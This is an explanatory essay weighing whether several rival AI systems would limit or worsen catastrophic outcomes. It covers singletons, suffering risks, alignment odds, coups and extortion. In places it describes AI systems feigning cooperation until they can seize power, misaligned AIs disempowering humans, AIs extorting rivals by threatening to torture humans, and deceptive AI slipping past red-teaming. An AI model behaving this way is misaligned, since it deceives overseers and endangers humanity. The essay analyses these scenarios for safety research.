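# Do Rival AI Systems Cap the Worst Outcomes or Make Them Worse?

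## What the question asks

Advanced artificial intelligence may become powerful enough that whoever controls it, or the AI itself, decides how the long-term future goes. Writers disagree about whether that power would be safer in one place or several. Several powerful AI systems, or several governments and companies that control them, might stop one another from doing something terrible. But they might also threaten and fight one another, and do harm that a single power would have no reason to do. The debate draws on AI safety, the study of war and bargaining, and a small literature about futures full of suffering. People on different sides often use the same words for different things.

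### One power or several

The debate takes the term *singleton* from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

A singleton need not be a tyrant or a single machine. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. A singleton can contain many different people and groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does today. It need not even have a government in the usual sense. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count them together as one agency, and he would say the same of a world in which everyone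 followed a single moral code that enforced itself. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Because the definition covers both democracies and dictatorships, anyone who argues that a singleton would be tyrannical needs a further reason.

In a *unipolar* world, one power decides the future, and in a *multipolar* world, several do. According to an entry on polarity at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, scholars of international relations use "multipolar" for more than two centres of power and "bipolar" for two, though some use "multipolar" for anything with more than one. Writers on AI mostly use the broader sense. In the Alignment Forum's glossary entry *Multipolar Scenarios*, the term covers any scenario where no single AI or agent takes over the world.

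The phrase "rival AI systems" can describe very different worlds. Beren Millidge's essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes an oligopoly of a few AIs from a world with an almost unlimited number of them. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, can model the oligopoly directly, but a world with so many AIs calls for the tools that economists and biologists use to study large populations.

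The *rivals* in a multipolar world are powerful AI systems with different goals, or states and firms that act through such systems. States and firms are included because a catastrophe between them would not require an AI with goals of its own. Clifton (2020) points out in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that people assisted by narrow but powerful AI tools could also fail disastrously to cooperate.

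The distinction between one power and several is less sharp than it sounds. If rivals signed agreements that none of them could break, and policed them well, the result might meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, since a self-enforcing code can satisfy it. A very successful multipolar world would then also be a singleton. Millidge similarly places *AI 2027*, a scenario about an AI race between the United States and China, under the single-power view, even in the version where the two leading AIs form a coalition and divide the world between them. Some people who praise a balance of power for its treaties may have much the same world in mind as some who praise a singleton for ending conflict.

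### Which outcomes count as the worst

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave the standard definition of an existential risk: a risk that intelligent life from Earth will be wiped out or will permanently lose most of what it could have become. Its examples range from a sudden man-made disaster to a civilisation that slowly loses everything we value. This category is too broad for the question about rivals, because an arrangement that makes one of these disasters less likely could make another more likely, so it helps to separate three kinds of disaster.

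One of the worst outcomes is human extinction, or a permanent loss of control to AI systems. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, surveyed what experts have written about this and found a range of routes. At one end, a single system behaves cooperatively until it is strong enough to seize power. At the other, people gradually hand over control as AI replaces them in the economy, politics and social life. Humans might survive some of these routes but would no longer decide anything important.

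In a permanent tyranny, a very small group of humans still holds power. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a small group with the best AI systems could come to make all the important decisions and then use its advantage to entrench itself. Permanence matters because humanity could eventually recover from a tyranny that ended. For that reason, Bostrom classed even an extremely horrible Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as an "endurable" risk. A singleton might prevent recovery, because its rulers could use surveillance, mind control and other security technologies to keep any challenger from emerging. Bostrom thought it might then be stable forever.

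The third kind is a future worse than an empty one. Risks of such a future are called *s-risks*, short for suffering risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, first defined them as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. "Significant" here is relative to the future suffering that our actions could affect, so an s-risk need not make the whole future bad. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. This counts as an s-risk even though there would be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, and many people would still prefer this future to an empty universe. The debate about rivals mostly concerns more severe cases, where the suffering outweighs the good.

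DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts these risks by cause. *Incidental* s-risks are side effects, such as the suffering of vast numbers of digital minds that a civilisation puts to work (whether digital minds could suffer is controversial). *Agential* s-risks come from deliberate harm, for instance by a sadistic ruler or by an AI that carries out a threat to cause suffering. *Natural* s-risks arise without any agent causing them, as when animals evolve and suffer on planets that nobody visits. Rivalry affects agential s-risks most directly, because a threat needs a target, though a sadist with sole control could do as much harm without a rival.

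Nobody knows how likely any of this is. DiGiovanni grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. There is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents would have reasons to shape the future towards something other than suffering. Althaus and Gloor reply that many different routes lead to such futures, so the chance of at least one occurring may be fairly high even if each is improbable. The arithmetic is sound, but the combined chance is fairly high only if the individual routes are not vanishingly unlikely, and there are no figures for that.

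### What it would mean to cap them

The claim that rival AI systems cap the worst outcomes could mean that the worst possible outcome is less terrible when there are rivals. It could also mean that this outcome is just as terrible but less likely, or only that the future is better on average. The average here is the *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

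These can differ, as the following simple example shows, using only invented numbers. "Mass executed threats" are threats to do something dreadful on a huge scale that the threatener carries out because the target did not give in.

| Outcome (all numbers invented) | Value | Chance with one power | Chance with several powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | +100 | 60% | 75% |
| Extinction | 0 | 30% | 20% |
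| Tyranny | −100 | 10% | 4% |
| Mass executed threats | −1,000 | 0% | 1% |
| **Expected value** | | **50** | **61** |

With one power, the good future contributes 60 points and tyranny takes away 10, which leaves 50. With several rival powers, the good future contributes 75, tyranny takes away 4 and executed threats take away another 10, which leaves 61. The average outcome is therefore better with several powers.

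They do worse on the other two meanings. The worst outcome under a single power is tyranny, at −100, while several powers make an outcome of −1,000 possible, raising its chance from zero to 1 percent. Yet if "the worst outcomes" means everything worse than extinction, rivals halve the chance, from 10 percent to 5. The table therefore supports both the claim that rivals cap the worst outcomes and the claim that they make them worse, depending on which meaning is used.

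The rivals' lead in expected value is also fragile. Moving one percentage point of probability from the good future to executed threats lowers the expected value by 11, because the world loses one point of good and gains ten of harm. The two worlds tie at 50 when the chance of executed threats is 2 percent, and at 3 percent the world with several powers scores 39.

But the zero in the single power's column was generous. If the single power has a 1 percent chance of a sadistic ruler who makes the future as bad as the executed threats would, and that 1 percent again comes out of the good future's chance, it also scores 39. More generally, with the other rows held fixed, several powers score higher as long as their chance of the −1,000 outcome exceeds the single power's by less than two percentage points. No one can measure such chances with anywhere near that precision.

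The −1,000 is just as uncertain. With the original chances, the two worlds would tie if executed threats were worth −2,100 instead, and the choice between those figures is partly moral. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives reasons why the harm could be so large. Some moral views count bad things more heavily than good ones, and some very bad things may take far fewer resources to create than anything good enough to make up for them. In either case, they argue, most of the value of the future could be lost even if only a small fraction of resources went into executed threats. They say they have not looked into threats in any depth, and that public writing on the topic is very limited, partly because learning about it can make threats more likely. A reader who weighs happiness and suffering equally, and thinks they take about the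 same resources to produce, would have little reason to go as low as −1,000. One who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would object to adding up the rows at all.

The columns also group together very different cases. "One power" includes both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship, and a sensible estimate of the chance of tyranny under one would be absurd for the other. Since the ranking depends on small probabilities that nobody can measure, most of the useful argument is about mechanisms, such as who would have a reason to cause a terrible outcome and what could stop them.

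### Where the debate came from

Bostrom first described the singleton in informal remarks in 2002, which he wrote up in the 2005 note. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. He argued that a good singleton could solve problems that a world of independent powers might never solve, including arms races, a scramble for space that uses up shared resources, a single state using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else, and evolutionary pressures that lead to dreadful outcomes. But he also wrote that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, and he warned that trying to create one by force, in a world where others have real power, could itself be damaging and dangerous. He later discussed multipolar AI scenarios in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

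According to Millidge, writers on AI tended to assume until recently that one system would end up in control of everything. The outcome would then depend on whether that system was *aligned*, meaning that its goals matched those of the people it was meant to serve. If it was not, extinction was the likely result and s-risks were the worst case. Worlds with many AIs seemed, if anything, worse, because no one could make sure that every AI was aligned, and competition might wear away the good values of those that started out aligned. Millidge himself has made that argument, though he now also sees advantages in such worlds.

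Concern about conflict between AIs came largely from people worried about suffering. In 2016 Althaus and Gloor noted in passing that an actor without compassion could extort a compassionate one by threatening terrible outcomes. In 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk published Jesse Clifton's research agenda, which made such dangers its main subject. It covers destructive conflict and coercion between actors with advanced AI, and situations where everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

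Clifton wrote that a unipolar outcome looks preferable at first sight, because a single dominant actor has no equal to fight, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance". That condition is important, because the struggle to become the single power may be the most dangerous part. He also doubted that the matter was so simple, given how much scholars of international relations have written about which distributions of power are safest. He left the question open.

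People now give roughly three answers. Some hold that rivals limit the worst outcomes, because no ruler or AI can do its worst while others are strong enough to stop it. Others hold that rivals make the worst outcomes worse, because they give powerful agents someone to threaten and fight. Still others think that the number of powers determines little by itself, and that the result depends on the agreements between them and on *deterrence*, the use of threats to keep someone from acting.

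## The case that rivals cap the worst outcomes

People who think rivals limit the worst outcomes expect some AIs and some rulers to turn out badly, and they want a bad one to meet resistance. They mostly do not expect rival AIs to be kind. They argue that with many AIs, humanity depends less on any single one being aligned, and that weak parties can have influence when strong ones compete. They also argue that a ruler without rivals could make cruelty permanent, and that many developers would find more faults than one would.

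### Spreading the bet

The simplest version of the bet comes from *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. It seems never to have appeared in a journal. *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*, the Center for AI Safety's profile of a former fellow, lists the paper without a journal but names one for another paper by the pair.

In their draft, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a system that plans strategically and seeks power, has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeats all the others, it has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If a large population of AGIs survives instead, about a tenth of them are likely to be aligned, by the law of large numbers. They think humanity has a better chance of surviving with a tenth of the superintelligences on its side than with a 90 percent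 risk of having none.

A tenth may not be enough. The paper says that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of AGIs is aligned, but it doesn't say how large that is, and the result depends heavily on the answer. Suppose there are ten AIs, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned (the chances may not be independent if developers train the AIs in similar ways). The chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If humanity needs two aligned AIs, the chance of having enough falls to 26 percent. If it needs three, the chance is 7 percent, which is lower than the 10 percent chance that a single AI would be aligned.

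In general, if each of n AIs has probability p of being aligned, the chance that at least k of them are aligned is the sum of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for every i from k to n. C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i AIs out of n. With p at 10 percent, the formula gives these chances:

| Share of AIs that must be aligned | Chance with 1 AI | Chance with 10 AIs | Chance with 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
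| At least 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| At least 10% | 10% | 65% | 55% |
| At least 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| At least 30% | 10% | 7% | almost 0% |

A large population of AIs therefore makes the outcome nearly certain. A hundred AIs make humanity almost safe if it can survive with 5 percent of them on its side, but they almost guarantee disaster if it needs 20 percent. In the second case, humanity's chance of survival would be about fifty times higher with a single AI.

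Nobody has a good estimate of what share of AIs must be aligned to protect humanity. A small share might be enough if they only have to protect some people and some territory, since that could take few resources compared with what superintelligences control. But if attacking is easy, the share might have to be very large. For example, if any one AI could release a disease that kills everyone, even nine aligned AIs out of ten might not be enough.

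The result also depends on how good alignment methods are. If humanity needs three aligned AIs out of ten, ten draws give better odds than one only when each AI has more than about a 13 percent chance of being aligned. At 20 percent, ten draws give humanity a 32 percent chance of getting enough aligned AIs, compared with a 20 percent chance that a single AI is aligned. So someone who thinks alignment will probably fail can rely on this argument only if they are confident that very few aligned AIs are enough.

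Even when the argument works, it shows that rivals help avoid total loss more than that they improve the average outcome. Suppose that how well the future goes is proportional to the share of power that aligned AIs hold. With a single AI, there might be a 10 percent chance that aligned AIs hold all the power, while with a very large population of AIs, they would be certain to hold about 10 percent of it. The expected share is the same in both cases. Having many AIs makes sense for someone who would accept a much smaller share to avoid getting nothing, and many people feel that way about human survival.

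The same multiplication applies to bad draws. If each AI has a 1 percent chance of being actively cruel, the chance that at least one of ten is cruel is almost 10 percent. Whether that matters depends on what one bad AI can do while the others are watching. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that if any one of several AGIs has an incentive to seize power, it could destabilise the whole system, though the paper admits that such interactions are difficult to formalise. The conjecture points to a gap in the argument for many draws, which accounts for friendly AIs but not for the damage a single hostile one could do.

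Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that even if many superintelligences are aligned, a long and indecisive war between AIs could leave humanity as a "civilian casualty". They accept that if lasting conflict is likely enough, a one-time gamble on a single AI would be safer, but they do not estimate how likely such a conflict is. They call their preference for many AIs tentative, and most of their paper models whether an AI that gets ahead could attack before others can defend themselves.

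### Humans as a coalition partner

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think humans might keep some influence even if most AIs are misaligned. In international relations, small states often get some of what they want by joining coalitions, and humans might do the same among AIs.

An example with invented numbers shows how rivalry between AIs could give humans bargaining power. Suppose two misaligned AIs each hold 45 percent of the world's power, humans hold the remaining 10 percent, and any alliance with more than half will win. Each AI needs a partner, and humans are as useful a partner as the other AI, although they are much weaker. Both AIs therefore have a reason to offer humans good terms. But if the split is 55, 35 and 10, the strongest AI can win even if the other AI and humans join forces. The coalition argument therefore depends on no AI being close to dominance.

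An AI might also protect humans without making a deal with them. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), suggests that some AIs might block an attempt to exterminate humanity because they expect the extermination to benefit their rivals more than themselves. AIs might also be too busy with one another to attack humans, who could use the time to recover and quietly build strength.

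Rivalry could also lead an AI to confront humans. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* describes a case in which one of two misaligned AGIs confronts humans first to get ahead of the other, perhaps in a race for resources. In the example above, an AI with 45 percent could reach a majority by gaining the humans' 10 percent, either through a deal or by conquest. Its choice would depend on how well humans can defend themselves and whether the other AI would come to their aid in time.

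Humans would also need to keep something worth bargaining for. *Liberty by Design*, a book about AI and political freedom, points out that companies, governments and armies all need human labour today, so people can make an institution fail if enough of them leave. Automation takes that power away. The book focuses on human leaders who would no longer need the public, but misaligned AIs would need human workers even less. Small states can offer allies ports, soldiers, votes and trade, but it is less clear what humans could offer a superintelligence that it could not make or take for itself.

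The number of AIs does not by itself determine how safe humans are. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considers a world with many misaligned systems of similar ability, competing and making deals with one another. Humans could permanently lose all power there, just as they could under one dominant AI. For Carlsmith, the question is whether "*humans* have been left out". A stable balance between AIs might benefit them without helping anyone else.

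### A ruler with no rivals

Concentrated power is a worry even if AI is aligned. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which an AGI with its own goals might disempower humanity, while an AGI that reliably serves its owners gives them the ability to do so. If a few people had a monopoly or near-monopoly on such systems, they could take control of everyone else however they liked. Under a cruel ruler, better alignment could make things worse, because the AI would carry out cruel orders more reliably.

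David Althaus and Tobias Baumann noted in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had a part in some of history's greatest catastrophes. They argued that such people could cause both existential risks and s-risks if they had advanced AI. Allison Duettmann's essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that if one organisation holds ultimate power, people inside it will compete hard for the top position, and the competition often favours those who are willing to be ruthless. Even an organisation founded by good people might therefore end up with a ruthless leader.

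Would-be dictators have always been held back by their need for soldiers who obey and officials who turn up to work, and AI could also remove that check. *Liberty by Design* argues that with a fully automated army, a motivated commander could simply take power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes several ways this might happen. A head of state could replace people in the army and government with AIs that are loyal only to him. A developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup.

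Rivals would help more in some of these cases than in others. If several developers have AI of similar quality, no small group has exclusive access to the best systems. Independent developers might also find hidden loyalties if they can inspect one another's work. But a competing domestic AI company could do little to stop a president whose robot army obeys only him, unless the army also uses that company's systems.

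Once in power, a ruler could use AI to stay there. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists tools that governments already use for surveillance and control of information, including citywide face recognition, software that takes down social media posts in real time, and dashboards that try to predict crimes. With no foreign power to defeat the ruler or shelter his opponents, nothing outside the regime could bring it down. This is the permanent tyranny that Bostrom warned of, and it could become an s-risk if the ruler were fanatical or sadistic.

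Rivals can limit a tyranny without fighting it, by giving its subjects somewhere to go and another source of information. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist and novelist Naam (2026) connects his views to his family's experience. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States at age three. His father learned how much the Egyptian government had lied only after reading uncensored books in America, which he could not have found anywhere under a worldwide dictatorship.

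In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam argues that the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of experience, while the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on thought experiments. He puts the burden of proof on those who want a singleton. Duettmann similarly writes that unipolar government has historically coincided with totalitarianism, severe human rights abuses and even genocide.

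There is strong evidence that unchecked power inside a country is dangerous, but that evidence is less useful for judging whether the world needs several powers. Powerful foreign rivals did not prevent the worst crimes of Hitler, Stalin or Mao. Foreign armies ended Hitler's rule after twelve years, but Stalin and Mao held power until they died. So rivals have sometimes limited how long a tyranny lasts and how far it spreads, which is the benefit this argument depends on, but they have been much worse at preventing atrocities. Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so there is no record of how a singleton behaves. Naam's historical comparison is mainly between open and closed societies, and Bostrom's democratic world republic would be an open society as well as a singleton.

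Nuclear weapons offer another historical comparison. African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* points out that they have been used in war only when a single country had them. It puts China seven months behind the United States in AI and argues that such a small gap is good, because neither country would accept limits on AI without rough parity. But the nuclear record is a single case. The United States dropped both bombs in August 1945, at the end of a world war, and did not use another in the four years before the Soviet Union tested its own, so it is hard to know how much of the later restraint came from having a rival.

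*Misalignment or misuse?* notes that if many people have an AGI, any one of them could try to use it to subjugate everyone else. Each attempt is less likely to succeed when others can resist, but there may be more attempts, and even failed ones are dangerous. Duettmann warns that if one project looked likely to take over the world, rival powers might launch a catastrophic attack first. She counts this against the unipolar path because the bid for sole control provokes the attack, though rivals would carry it out.

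### Finding faults and helping defenders

In the arguments so far, rivals mainly provide resistance. Naam and Duettmann also think a world of many AIs would be better at noticing and repairing mistakes.

Naam calls his position "plural AI", meaning that as many people as possible should have access to capable AI. He thinks this is the best way to let people who run websites and other systems make them more secure. He also thinks several competing companies would be much safer than one laboratory, even if they all kept their models private. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would make a monopoly even less likely. Naam, who spent thirteen years at Microsoft, argues that language models lack the network effects that kept people tied to one operating system. If customers can switch models with little effort or expense, no company can easily lock them in. He would also like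 researchers to use their AIs to check one another's.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that when developers release a model, the public often finds problems that the company's own red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) missed. A single organisation would usually spend less on looking for such problems than a whole ecosystem would, so a deceptive AI might have a better chance of fooling it. Keeping all advanced AI in one place also creates a single point of failure. One accident there could be catastrophic, and the site would be an obvious target for attack or extortion.

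Duettmann's model for a safer arrangement comes from computer security. The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, divides a computer's software into isolated parts. Each part can use only the memory and functions it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who breaks into one part gains little control over the rest. Its designers proved mathematically that this isolation works, and autonomous systems running seL4 withstood attacks in a challenge by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Duettmann takes this as evidence that a system can be strong even though each of its parts is breakable.

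However, the parts of an seL4 system are safe from one another because they all run on one central kernel, which enforces their permissions and which none of them can override. A similar enforcer for rival AIs would have to be one that no rival could defeat, which would be close to a singleton. Rivals might get some of the benefit without such an enforcer, through good security and limited access to each other's systems, but they would not have the mathematical guarantee.

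Giving everyone powerful tools also gives them to attackers. Duettmann lists this first among the risks of a multipolar world, in which many groups could gain the ability to attack civilisation with engineered diseases or sophisticated cyberattacks. A reader commenting on *Two AI futures to choose from* made the same point by imagining a world with a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Naam replies to such worries that every technology has caused damage, and that the proposed solutions can themselves lead to totalitarianism. His warning about the solutions is fair, but it does not show that the risk is small. In computer security, a defender who finds a flaw can usually fix it quickly, but a new disease may spread long before anyone has a vaccine, even if the defenders have the same AI as the attackers.

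People who favour rivals disagree on how many there should be. African Futures and Innovation wants the United States and China to be evenly matched but also wants to end open-weight models. It worries about a terrorist group with its own upgraded version of a leading model. Someone can still switch off a model that a company keeps private, but not one that people everywhere have copies of. Naam wants to give billions of people access. The nuclear comparison, if it holds, supports a few powerful rivals much better than wide access, since the treaties that followed the arms race were meant to keep the bomb away from most countries.

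Correction also requires someone to survive the mistake. Naam said he would change his mind if he really believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Many AI researchers already believe something close to this. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) reports a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues in which more than half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent.

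These estimates do not quite meet Naam's condition. The survey combines extinction with loss of power, and neither estimate distinguishes a disaster that one model could cause alone from one that would take many systems and a lot of human carelessness. Some people also find the estimates unconvincing. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, discusses Hubinger's figure and still worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. But anyone who accepts the estimates and thinks a single model could cause such a disaster holds the belief that Naam says would change his mind.

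People who expect very powerful AIs might still prefer many of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want several because they assume AIs will be powerful enough to shape the future almost alone. Their argument is therefore less similar to Naam's than it looks. Naam's works best if ordinary defences can handle any single AI, so that society can learn from accidents as it did with earlier technologies. Theirs is for a world where AIs are far beyond human control, and it depends on aligned AIs holding off the rest. Evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous weakens Naam's argument but has little effect on theirs.

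### Comparing the best and worst cases

Wu tries to settle the matter by comparing one AI with many in three situations, and decides for many AIs each time.

In the worst case, AIs enslave humans while humans are still useful, then neglect them, and finally eliminate any who get in the way. This could happen with one AI or several, but Wu thinks extermination is much less likely with several because they would interfere with one another's plans. In the best case, AIs want to help humans, and having one AI or several makes almost no difference until something goes wrong. For example, a well-meaning AI might misunderstand what people mean by happiness and keep everyone drugged. Nobody could stop it if it ruled alone, but other AIs could punish it or shut it down under rules that AIs and humans had agreed on in advance. In the middle case, some AIs support humans and others do not, and humans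 join their supporters against the rest.

Wu reaches this verdict by informal reasoning, without a mathematical model or data. Much of the verdict follows from the dissertation's definition of competition between AIs, in which none can destroy or control another and the situation stays stable for a significant time. These assumptions rule out a race that ends with one winner and make it much easier for AIs to restrain each other. The best case also assumes that the AIs agree on rules and enforce them.

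The middle case rests partly on a value judgement. Wu accepts that humans might choose badly and end up miserable, but thinks having a choice is better than having none, because they would at least have fought for their future. People who value human freedom for its own sake may agree, but those who only want to avoid the worst outcomes have no reason to if having a choice makes those outcomes more likely.

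Rivals could also produce outcomes worse than the dissertation's worst case, because one AI might harm humans to pressure another AI that cares about humans. The AIs in the dissertation harm humans only because humans are useful, irrelevant or in the way.

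## The case that rivals make the worst outcomes worse

People who think rivals make the worst outcomes worse mainly fear extortion, in which an AI threatens to torture humans unless a rival that cares about them gives up territory or computing power. They also worry that competition rewards developers who neglect safety and may eventually favour agents that want only to grow.

### Why a threat needs a second party

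A threat is a way to get something from someone else, so it is useless to an AI that already controls everything. Such an AI might still wipe out humanity to use the Earth for another purpose. But with nobody to extort, it would have no special reason to do the things humans dread most.

Rivals can use what others care about as leverage. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for something he considers worthless. She doesn't need to enjoy cruelty to make this threat, as long as she knows what Bob cares about. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, he loses the resources. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

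Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob loves, or to stop producing it. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) finds such threats less worrying, because a threat to cause a specific harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources. If so, extortion tends towards outcomes worse than an empty world.

This creates a problem for Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument that many AIs would give humanity a better chance of having some on its side. An aligned AI might protect humans, but its concern for them would also make them useful hostages. If no AI cared about humans, none could gain anything by threatening to torture them. Partial success at alignment could therefore lead to a worse outcome than complete failure. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that agents with good values are less likely to make threats, so these agents could lose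 most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

However, removing rivals removes only one reason to cause suffering, which is to gain leverage. A sadistic dictator with no rivals would still be cruel. The argument is therefore strongest when it compares several AIs with a single indifferent one, and much weaker when the single power would be a human dictator.

A world government would not necessarily end extortion either. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that any legal system could reliably prevent value-destroying threats while remaining stable and acceptable to everyone. Existing laws forbid threats of violence and some kinds of blackmail, but not all value-destroying threats. A democratic world republic could contain many groups with different values and their own resources, and those groups might threaten one another. So the danger comes partly from differences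 in values, which can persist even under a single government.

### How small a share of threats would be enough

Moorhouse and MacAskill have not studied threats closely and do not estimate how many threats rivals would carry out. But simple arithmetic shows how much a given number of carried-out threats would matter.

Suppose that a share *t* of all resources goes into executed threats and that everyone uses the rest as well as possible. Let the best possible future have a value of 1. Let *w* be the number of units of good it would take to make up for the harm that one unit of resources can do. The future is then worth:

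(1 − t) − wt

The future's value reaches zero when t = 1/(1 + w). At half that share, the future loses half its value and stops being what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "mostly great".

| How much harm outweighs good (w) | Share of resources that halves the future's value | Share that makes it worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1% |

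If 1 percent of resources goes into executed threats, the future is still worth 98 percent of the best possible one to a person who sets *w* at 1, but it is slightly worse than nothing to a person who sets *w* at 100.

The weight *w* combines a moral judgement with a factual one. Someone might think that suffering counts five times as much as an equal amount of happiness, and that a given amount of resources can produce four times as much suffering as happiness. Their *w* would be 20, and executed threats would cancel out everything good if they used just under 5 percent of resources.

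People with suffering-focused views accept a large *w*. Those who believe no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would make it infinite, so carrying out any threat of such suffering would be enough. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, would set it at 1 unless suffering turned out to take fewer resources to produce. MacAskill puts the moral part of *w* at around 4 to 10 after allowing for his uncertainty about which moral view is right. Even so, he suspects that improving good futures is generally a higher priority than preventing s-risks, partly because he expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad ones.

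The formula is generous in one respect, since it assumes that all the other resources go to the best possible use. MacAskill expects a future in which humanity survives to achieve less than a tenth of what it could. If the remaining resources produced only a tenth of their potential value, executed threats would cancel it out at 9 percent of resources when *w* is 1, at 1 percent when it is 10, and at 0.1 percent when it is 100. (His estimate may already allow for some threats, so these figures could count them twice.)

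It is also pessimistic in assuming that executed threats do as much harm as the resources allow, since a threatener might need to do much less to be taken seriously. Threats that succeed don't count towards *t*, because the victim gives in and the threatener doesn't need to carry them out. If rivals used only a millionth of their resources on executed threats, even someone with a *w* of 100 would lose about a hundredth of 1 percent of the future's value. The argument depends on this share being small but not tiny, and there is no evidence about its size.

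Moorhouse and MacAskill assume a "small but meaningful" share and work out what follows under different moral views. Under some views, there is an upper limit to how good the future can be, while under others, more resources can always make it better. They also differ on whether to add up good and bad things together or separately.

| Moral view | If bads weigh about as much as goods | If bads weigh much more than goods |
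|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, goods and bads added together | A mostly great future is likely | Unlikely |
| Upper limit, goods and bads added separately | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| No upper limit | Uncertain | Unlikely |

The middle row is bleak because a huge civilisation could reach the limit on how much value good things can add, and then have no way to offset the bad ones. If the limit on how much bad things can subtract is at least as large, the future is worth nothing at best. If that limit is much larger or doesn't exist, the future is probably worse than nothing. Most of these views are sensitive to whether threats are carried out, so Moorhouse and MacAskill want people to try hard to prevent that, even if it takes considerable sacrifice.

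### Trade between rivals

The variety of values that makes threats possible also makes trade possible, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider trade one of the best reasons for hope. They doubt that everyone will come to agree on the right values and act on them. They think it more realistic that some people will, and that those people will trade with everyone else.

Suppose most people want a pleasant ordinary utopia, while a small group wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group could have every other reachable galaxy, so both would get nearly everything they want. Or suppose most people care little about digital minds but could treat them well while giving up little. A minority that cares about such minds could pay for better treatment. A single ruler who didn't care would have nobody to trade with, which is why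 the essay lists concentrated power as an obstacle to a good future.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes a hypothetical conflict between two sides. One wants to preserve wild ecosystems, and the other wants to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means removing most habitats. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning complete control. Each values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so fighting is worth 50 to each. They could instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the first side cares about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. If each side values that compromise at 60, both do better than by fighting.

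Some values leave less room for trade. Two groups that want every available galaxy for completely different purposes may gain little from a deal. Tomasik also describes an agent for whom twice the resources are worth four times as much. For this agent, half the universe is worth only a quarter of the whole, so it would rather take a 50 percent chance of getting everything than a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare, but he accepts that any compromise will favour the powerful, so animals and digital minds would depend on a strong party taking their side.

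Technology that helps rivals trade might also help them threaten one another, because an agent that can prove it will keep a promise may be able to prove it will carry out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make contracts that nobody can break. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly suggests that AI could help states make binding commitments, and it predicts new opportunities for both cooperation and coercion.

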